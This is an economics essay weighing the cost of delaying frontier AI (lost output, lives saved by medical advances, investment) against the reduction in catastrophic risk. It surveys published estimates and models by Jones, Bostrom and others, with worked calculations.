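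In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest estimating growth by starting with how rich people will be and working backwards. Someone who expects Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7% a year, while someone who expects them to be ten times as rich is predicting 16.6%. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

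Moll and Imas are not sceptical about the technology. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but that double-digit growth would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
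- AI automates research well enough to make technology itself advance explosively.

If AI makes legal letters almost free, households will spend less on them and more on things like childcare and housing. Growth will then depend increasingly on work that AI has not automated.

The case for much faster growth is that automation replaces workers, whose numbers grow slowly, with machines, which people can keep building. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulated growth exceeds 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows this. They doubt that the real economy will meet the theory's conditions so soon, and have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

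Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three possible paths to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. They multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect by how widely people use it for those tasks, then estimated the effect on output:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
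| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Growth without AI would be 2%. The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the median answers implied a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

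These forecasts imply very different losses from a one-year delay. The table below multiplies the extra growth above 2% by $30 trillion:

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Loss in each year of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.10–0.16 | $30–48 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.4 | $120 billion |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 2–3 | $600–900 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 3.4 | $1.0 trillion |
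| Amodei, growth of 10–15% | 8–13 | $2.4–3.9 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 13.4 | $4.0 trillion |

Most of these loss estimates are too high for a slowdown of frontier AI, because the forecasts cover all of AI's effects, including those from wider use of existing models. TIME reports an estimate by Anthropic researchers that current models alone could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year if businesses adopt them fully over a decade. Subtracting that from the 2 to 3 points in Moll and Imas's baseline leaves 0.2 to 1.2 points for frontier progress. This is only a rough guide, because the two estimates come from different methods.

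The substantial scenario gives a similar answer. In 2030, AI can do 30% of tasks and people use it for 40% of those, so it affects 12% of all tasks. If capabilities stopped at 20% of tasks but use still reached 40%, AI would affect 8%. If the GDP gain shrank in proportion, it would fall from 8.3% to about 5.5%. Frontier progress would account for the other 2.8 percentage points, or roughly 0.7% of output a year. This probably understates the contribution of frontier progress, since better models would also raise productivity on tasks that AI can already do.

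The 0.5% in the example is therefore plausible, though somewhat cautious for anyone who accepts these forecasts. Wolfers (2026), in *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?*, says economists would be thrilled if AI raised total growth from 2% to 3%. If new frontier models accounted for half of that increase, they would add the 0.5% assumed here.

### Lives and medical progress

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If he is right, an estimate of 10,000 lives a year is far too low. About three million Americans die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point a year late would mean about 300,000 more deaths, a loss of $3 trillion at $10 million per life.

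Clinical trials limit how soon advanced AI could save lives through new drugs. A new drug commonly spends most of a decade in human trials before approval, so a model released this year would save few people this way until the 2030s. As with other late benefits, this lag reduces the cost of delay by only about a fifth. If the ten-year loss in the example began eight years later, its present value would fall from $0.85 trillion to $0.67 trillion.

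The cost would fall further if trials were the bottleneck. There are only so many patients, hospitals and regulators, so a drug discovered a year earlier might wait a year longer for testing. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that researchers can show more quickly that a very effective drug works. That seems right for a drug that quickly shrinks tumours, but less convincing for treatments that slow dementia or ageing, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients decline. Some side effects also take years to appear, however effective the drug is.

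AI can also save lives without new drugs, for example by helping doctors diagnose cancer earlier. Hospitals can already save some of these lives with existing models, and a frontier slowdown would not stop them from doing so.

The result also depends on the assumed value of each life. With the $6 million that Muller and colleagues used for air pollution, the lives in the example add $0.51 trillion and the correction factor is 1.4. With the roughly $13 million that the US Department of Transportation uses, they add $1.11 trillion and the factor is 1.9. The example's own figure of $10 million can be checked by converting it to a yearly payment per person. Saving 10,000 lives a year cuts the average American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 34,000, so the example assumes that each person would pay about $290 a year for that reduction.

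### Counting investment as a benefit

The example showed how output can understate the cost of delay, but output can also overstate it, because GDP counts spending on AI investment as soon as it happens. An opinion column in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2026) argues that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution by including huge capital spending, and understate its broader effect by missing gains elsewhere in the economy.

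Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, estimates US AI investment at about $430 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP. He assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in spending on software and computing equipment since 2023, then adds spending on data centres. This investment is what society spends to get the benefits of AI. If a one-year slowdown stopped all of it, an analyst who looked at GDP and added $430 billion to the $150 billion of benefits lost in the first year would be counting saved spending as a loss. Similarly, a family that postpones building an extension loses a year's use of the room, but not the builder's fee.

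A delay could free builders, engineers and power equipment for other work. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), the blogger Matthew Yglesias criticises people who subtract data-centre construction from GDP growth and conclude that the economy would barely have grown without it. He calls this partial equilibrium thinking, changing one thing while holding the rest of the economy fixed. If AI companies stopped bidding for electricians and transformers, some would go to housing and factory builders who had been unable to afford them.

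This takes time, and the transition could be costly. If a third of the resources sat idle for a year, the loss would be about $143 billion, almost as much as the yearly benefit in the example. Falling share prices could also make households cut their spending, which Baker thinks depends heavily on stock-market gains. The risk grows with the size of the boom, and Kotlikoff (2026) writes in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* that AI is on track to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028. An analyst should include these losses as a separate, temporary cost instead of counting all the missing investment.

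She should also subtract the investment needed to produce the future benefits. If the $150 billion yearly gain in output needed $60 billion a year of extra data centres, the net gain would be $90 billion, and a one-year delay would cost $0.77 trillion of output instead of $1.28 trillion. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that the industry's $1 trillion bet may need productivity to nearly triple to pay off. If some of that money is going to projects that will never pay for themselves, postponing those projects would save resources.

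In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) argues that Americans should be more comfortable with losing the bet on AI. He points out that the money invested so far equals only a year or two of GDP growth. At 2% growth in a $30 trillion economy, that is $0.6 trillion to $1.2 trillion. He thinks the possible benefits and dangers of very powerful AI are both vastly larger. His comparison supports ignoring investors' past losses when setting policy, since the money is spent whether or not development continues. It does not show that the losses from a delay would be small, because the future benefits would still arrive later.

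### Published estimates of the cost

In a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma estimated a much higher cost of delay than the one in the worked example. He modelled a "takeoff", the point at which AI agents can replace human workers and copy themselves, and estimated the value of reaching it a year earlier. At an 8% discount rate, the median value across 1,000 simulations was 60% of a year's GDP, or about $1.4 trillion for each month. In the worked example, a month's delay costs about $0.11 trillion of output.

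Part of the difference is that Sytsma's scenario involves far more capable AI. In an average simulation, output in 2045 is over three times what it would be if AI remained a tool. The value of a year varies widely, falling below 20% of GDP in 5% of simulations and exceeding 380% in another 5%. All the simulations assume that the agents are safe and work for human ends, and Sytsma warns that rushing could undermine the safety work that makes this possible.

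His method also seems to overstate the cost. It values an earlier takeoff by adding up all year-to-year growth, including the 1.8% a year the economy would have had without AI. By a rough calculation, that ordinary growth accounts for nearly a third of the median estimate. Bringing AI forward would not bring forward the growth that comes from a larger population or from human research.

The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), measures the loss to AI customers rather than to the whole economy. He models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Some of his policies have the laboratory learn about safety before it resumes development. In the one with the smallest loss to customers, the laboratory spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of AI services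 over five years. Under a more demanding policy they lose 13% over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

Those percentages are small partly because computing power grows so fast in the model that most of the value comes late in the five years. But Gan's policies are more disruptive at first than an ordinary pause in frontier training, because customers lose access even to existing AI models during the initial safety work. Most real proposals would leave those models running.

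The investor Peter McCluskey published a much more alarming estimate on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in May 2026. He considered a two-year international pause starting in 2028, which would limit data centres above a certain size, cut spending on AI training by 90% and slow improvement in AI capabilities to a fifth of its normal speed. The two years would bring 0.4 years' worth of normal progress, so the effective delay by the end of the pause would be 1.6 years.

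In his main scenario, the S&P 500 falls by 27.8% immediately and is still down 17.6% a year later. The present value of lost AI revenue to 2040 is $112 trillion, almost 90 times the output loss in the worked example.

Two of McCluskey's assumptions explain much of this. He assumes that, without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue would reach $200 trillion that year, far more than the whole world produces today. He presents these figures as what markets might predict in 2028, not as his own forecast. He also assumes that regulation would hold AI progress to half its unrestricted rate after the pause ends. If revenue instead returned to its unrestricted growth rate in 2030, the total loss before discounting would be about 40% smaller, by a rough calculation from his yearly figures.

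McCluskey's stock-market figures are an especially poor guide to the cost of a year's delay. In his model, a one-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by 27.5% and a four-year pause lowers it by 29.6%, so most of the fall does not depend on the length of the pause. Some of the fall reflects panic and forced selling, which he expects to be brief. Share prices measure expected profits, so they leave out what customers gain from AI and include profits that companies make at other people's expense. McCluskey calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary and publishes results for alternatives. He expects to support a pause once one becomes politically feasible.

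### Effective delay

All these estimates depend on how much later the benefits would arrive. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If the benefits were delayed by the same amount, the lost output in the worked example would be about $9 billion, compared with $147 billion if they were delayed by the full six weeks.

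Little time is lost because other research continues, and Anthropic can apply whatever its researchers have learned since November to the model it starts in January.

A slowdown can also have a longer effect than its announced length. Lifland reports the group's estimates for a rule that would make companies wait before using a new model for AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
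|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The effects add up because each generation of AI helps build the next, so a wait at one stage also holds back later stages. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and those for 60 to 90 days assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

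Gan's model can be used to estimate how much of the time lost to a longer pause might be made up afterward. In his main scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Suppose a laboratory stops capability research for a year at the start of this period, then resumes it with the usual half of its computing power, which has quadrupled by then. By a rough calculation, it would reach the end of the period only about five months late.

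To keep the delay at a full year, a regulator would also have to limit research after the pause. Gan shows that the laboratory could follow its original path exactly one year late by using an eighth of its computing power for research instead of half. It could use the rest to serve customers, which would offset some of their loss from waiting for better models.

Whether a delay postpones benefits by as little as it postpones dangers depends on which benefits the analyst counts. The largest gains in the growth forecasts would come from AI that can do most white-collar work, and the most serious dangers come from similarly capable systems. If a six-week delay at one company postpones those capabilities by three days, it should postpone the benefits that depend on them by about three days too.

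Near-term benefits can be delayed longer. If Anthropic releases its next model six weeks late, its customers may wait the full six weeks for it. If the model would be worth $10 billion a year more to them than the current one, the wait costs them about $1.2 billion, or $0.4 billion if a competitor's model provides two-thirds of that extra value. They may recover some of the loss if the extra research time improves the model.

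Under a waiting period on AI research, a company could release a new model to customers immediately, and the harm to customers would come from later models arriving late. The analyst therefore needs to estimate the delay to benefits and the delay to dangers separately.

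## Weighing the cost of delay against catastrophic risk

Once an analyst has estimated what a delay would cost, she can work out how much danger it must remove to be worth that cost. A delay passes if:

Δp × L + H > C

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss if one happens, C is the corrected cost of delay, and H is the value of any other avoided harms not already subtracted from C.

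At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. If a one-year delay lowers the probability of that catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000, the reduction in risk is worth $1.7 trillion. In the worked example, the delay costs $1.28 trillion of measured output, so it passes the cost-benefit test. It fails once the analyst includes the lives that the delayed medical advances would have saved, because they raise the cost to $2.13 trillion.

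Uncounted harms can reverse the verdict again, and so can consumer surplus:

| Present value, $ trillions | Gain from delay | Cost of delay | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output only | 1.70 | 1.28 | Yes |
| Add lives saved by medical advances | 1.70 | 2.13 | No |
| Add $60 billion a year of uncounted harms | 2.21 | 2.13 | Yes |
| Add $40 billion a year of consumer surplus | 2.21 | 2.47 | No |

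These reversals happen only because the example is close to the break-even point. The delay is worth its measured cost if it cuts the risk by at least 0.038 percentage points, and worth its corrected cost if it cuts the risk by at least 0.063. Between those two figures, correcting for lives changes the decision. If the delay cuts the risk by a full percentage point, the gain is $34 trillion, about 16 times the corrected cost, and none of the corrections in the table change the decision.

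More optimistic forecasts of AI's benefits raise the break-even point:

| Cost of a one-year delay | $ trillions | Cut in risk needed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Measured output in the example | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| Corrected cost in the example | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Corrected cost if progress never catches up | 8.33 | 0.25 |
| Sytsma's median for reaching "takeoff" a year later | 17 | 0.5 |
| All extra growth in the extreme scenario, for ten years | 34 | 1.0 |

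Whether a year's delay could achieve such cuts depends partly on how large the risk is. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A delay that removed a hundredth of a 5% risk would cut it by 0.05 percentage points, and one that removed a fifth would cut it by a full point. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, so this 20-fold range is as plausible as any narrower one. The error from using measured output is far smaller, a factor of 1.7 in the example.

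### Why the value of a statistical life fails for large risks

A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million means that someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Simple multiplication implies that she would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance and $1 million to avoid a 10% chance. But US GDP per person is only about $85,000 a year, so most people could not pay $1 million. The $3,400 trillion figure is likewise more than 100 times US GDP, so nobody could pay it, though it is useful for pricing a small cut in risk.

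The error goes the other way if the analyst asks how much money people would require to accept a risk. A person might take $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, but most people would not accept certain death for any sum, since they could not spend it.

A formula from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a draft of an article published in 2024, can show how large both errors are. Jones writes the benefit of a year of life as:

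u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. If average consumption today is 1 and γ is 2, the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Life today scores 6, doubling everyone's consumption raises the score to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it to 7.

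Applied to a one-off risk of death, the formula gives these yearly amounts as a share of today's consumption:

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most a person would pay to avoid it | Least a person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | No amount is enough |

So the value of a statistical life (VSL) works well for the 0.05-percentage-point cut in risk in the example and tolerably for a one-point cut. For a gamble with a 10% or 20% chance of killing everyone, the estimate depends mainly on whether it measures what people would pay to avoid the risk or what they would have to be paid to bear it.

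The VSL also leaves out anything that makes extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths. In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% risk of death either way. He acknowledges that many people think the two should not count equally, which would be a reason for more caution.

### Growth against extinction

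Jones first imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years, T, as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Society chooses T to maximise:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first term is the chance of survival, and the second is the benefit of living at the higher level of consumption. Society should keep running the AI as long as a year of life is worth less than g ÷ δ years of consumption.

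If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the ratio of growth to risk (g ÷ δ) is 10. A year of life is now worth six years' consumption, and this figure rises as people get richer, so society should run the AI until the figure reaches 10. At a 2% yearly risk, the ratio is only 5, which is already below six, so society should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

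At a 1% risk, the result depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Rich and poor people would also choose differently. If γ is 2, a person with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times her own consumption. She would want to run the AI at a 2% yearly risk, which the average person would refuse.

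In Jones's second model, society takes a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If society adopts AI, there is some chance that everyone dies at once. Otherwise, growth speeds up and the death rate may fall. With γ at 2, total welfare is proportional to:

U = 7 ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g)

Here m is the yearly death rate, g is growth in consumption, and 0.01 is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Without AI, U is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, U is 341.7. The largest risk worth taking is therefore 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%.

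| What AI brings if all goes well | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% |
| 15% growth | 5.6% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% |
| A tenth fewer deaths a year, no extra growth | 5.2% |
| 10% growth and half as many deaths a year | 29% |
| Infinite consumption and half as many deaths a year | 30% |

Jones calculated four of these results. Those for 15% growth and for a tenth fewer deaths come from putting other numbers into his formula.

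The table shows that the acceptable risk depends little on whether statistics capture all of AI's effect on consumption. If AI brought growth of 15% but the statistics recorded only 10%, correcting the error would raise the acceptable risk by 0.7 points. Even infinite unrecorded consumption would raise it by only 2.2 points, because a year of life would be only a sixth better than today. Longer life has no such ceiling, since each added year is worth about as much as the one before. Cutting deaths by a tenth, with no extra growth, justifies more risk than raising growth to 10%.

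This result depends on the assumption of a ceiling. When γ is close to 1, infinite consumption justifies a 93% risk of extinction. A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that the conclusion is close to the assumption, because people who don't care much about enormously good or bad futures won't give up much to reach or avoid them. Jones would presumably reply that the alternative is worse. If γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, and economists usually assume a higher value.

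Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

These limits apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Someone who thinks a 10% risk is worth taking may still prefer to wait a year if waiting lowers the risk to 8%.

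### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation has a small chance of dying each day, and the chances add up. The operation might kill him immediately, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. He could wait for a better surgeon, though he might die first. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

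In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, then gives people more expected years than never launching if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

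This is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. It implies these delays:

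| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch once it reaches 18.6%. At that point, another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but this gain would be cancelled out because 2.5% of people would die while waiting, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch. Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

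A 3% discount rate lengthens the wait before launch in this case from eight months to 2.6 years, because distant years of life count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose, so giving them extra weight would favor an earlier launch.

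Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In that version of the model, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

The short delays depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years of life, the best delay in the 20% case would be 10.8 years instead of eight months. Bostrom's model is therefore a poor guide to delaying the next few generations of AI, unless one of them would bring most of the medical gains.

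Bostrom also acknowledges that his model counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that a single decision-maker controls the timing. He writes that the model does not on its own support any particular policy.

### Objections and the interests of future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He cares about future generations, as many people do, and Bostrom's model gives that preference no weight. He also doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

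Häggström also complains that readers will take the paper as an argument for speed, while Bostrom can answer critics by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom has given critics much the same answer, saying he would not argue that the view is correct, but that it may be one part of a better view and is worth examining separately. He also argues that governments already care much less about people who might live thousands of years from now than about their current citizens. That is true, but it doesn't follow that current citizens are indifferent to extinction. A parent may care more about her daughter than about her distant descendants and still want humanity to survive.

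One critic proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the 20% case, this assumption lengthens the recommended delay from eight months to about 11 years and reduces the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.4%. A fairly modest concern for the future would therefore overturn the recommendation of a short wait.

Averages also obscure who is harmed. Bostrom says his probability of doom can stand for the expected share of people who die. Under his simplest model, a launch certain to kill 90% of humanity would then be worthwhile if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, because the average person would get 140 years instead of 40. He also tests versions in which extra years are worth less as life gets longer. Those versions make such gambles less attractive but still leave out consent.

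Other critics think Bostrom gives too little attention to medicine that could extend lives without superintelligence. He agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait. In one of his examples, people who expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years might sensibly postpone superintelligence for 50 years.

*Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003), Bostrom's best-known earlier argument about delay, counted future people and reached a very different conclusion. It argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the universe, so every year of delay is a huge loss. But it concluded that utilitarians should prioritize safety over speed in developing that technology.

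A delay loses a few years of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future's value, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. On this view, no plausible correction for unmeasured benefits could change the decision, as long as the delay lowered the risk.

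The two papers are consistent because they count different people. Still, in 2003 Bostrom thought that even utilitarians who care only about existing people should accept a modified version of his conclusion about safety. The 2026 model instead implies that existing people should often accept a large risk to avoid dying of old age.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Delaying advanced AI can be worthwhile even if the delay does not make AI safer, because people may learn in the meantime whether AI is dangerous. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about building on unspoilt land. If a government might later learn that the land is worth preserving, it should count losing the option to preserve it as a cost of building now.

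Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of bringing $100 billion of benefits and a 10% chance of doing $800 billion of damage, and nobody can undo its release. Releasing it now is worth $90 billion − $80 billion = $10 billion on average. If a year of testing would show which outcome to expect, and waiting would reduce the benefits by 5%, waiting is worth 0.9 × $95 billion = $85.5 billion on average.

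This advantage disappears if the developer can withdraw the system after the first $20 billion of damage. Releasing it now would then be worth $90 billion − $2 billion = $88 billion. It also disappears if testing reveals nothing, since waiting would then postpone the same risk.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it only when:

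extra output now > chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × lasting loss

The economists assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average if it comes at all. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors would be stuck with the technology. If 20 years pass safely, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

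A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the model assumes it would do more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so missing the early years matters less. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The model supports slow adoption more than it supports a pause in frontier research, because the technology keeps improving while sectors wait to use it. It also assumes that people learn about the danger while they wait, no matter how many sectors use the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises a reply from economist Joshua Gans, who argues that some harms, such as whether AI will replace workers, are hard to assess until people use it. If society can reverse or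 fix a rollout, slowing down would only slow the learning. Gans's argument is stronger for job losses than for a system that could escape human control, because nobody could count on reversing an escape.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Some patients die before a cure arrives, and developers may abandon a line of research if they are unsure of the rules. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

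Bostrom lists several ways a pause could even make Δp negative. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. If people conclude that an early pause achieved nothing, they may refuse a later one that would have helped more. He thinks some of these dangers are smaller if a leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up.

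An analyst therefore can't give extra weight to irreversibility on only one side of the comparison. She should ask what people will learn during the delay, whether they could learn it another way, and whether anyone would act on it.

### Safety investment compared with a slowdown

Safety investment can lower the risk without making anyone wait for AI's benefits. It passes if:

Δp × L > money spent + any delay it causes

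If a programme costs $20 billion a year for ten years, the present value of its cost is $170 billion. It breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, about a twelfth of the reduction that the one-year delay in the example needs to break even. The unmeasured benefits of frontier AI hardly count against the programme, because it does not delay them.

AI's unmeasured benefits can strengthen the case for reducing catastrophic risk, since they are part of the future that would be protected. In the second model from *The A.I. Dilemma*, surviving is worth 5% more if AI raises growth to 10%, and 41% more if it also halves the death rate. Someone who thinks statistics badly understate AI's potential benefits therefore has a reason to spend more on safety, even if she opposes a slowdown.

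Jones's 2025 chapter estimates how much to spend. People give up some consumption now to raise their chance of surviving to enjoy the rest of their lives. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, the best choice satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more to reduce it, and Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure. Multiplying that by a 1% risk and by 180, the value of a remaining life in years of consumption, implies that society should spend about 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

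His fuller model allows for diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how effective spending is. In the main case, the risk is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The danger arrives after ten years, and future generations are given no weight.

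| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Spending could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. Jones compares these figures with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he said the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

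The figures from the fuller model look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equations seem to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

Correcting this has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. The 15.8% and 8.3% results then apply to risks of 10% and 5%, the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers. At a 1% risk, the first dollar of spending would bring only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones's case for spending several percent of GDP therefore requires a larger risk than he assumes, or more effective spending.

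A much smaller programme would be easier to justify. Even at a 1% risk, if the first $10 billion reduced that risk by one hundredth, the benefit would be $340 billion. Early projects may be better value than later ones because researchers can start with the most promising.

Spending can also fail or backfire. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, meaning more than a thousandfold) points out that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse, and worries that a sudden $100 billion a year could do net harm. This is a good reason to increase spending gradually and check the results, but a weak reason to keep it at today's level.

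Safety investment and a slowdown can also affect each other's value, so more money for safety is not always a substitute for more time. In Bostrom's first timing model, if the risk starts at 50%, raising yearly safety progress from 10% to 50% shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9, because researchers finish sooner. If the risk starts at 20%, the same improvement lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years, because each year of waiting achieves much more.

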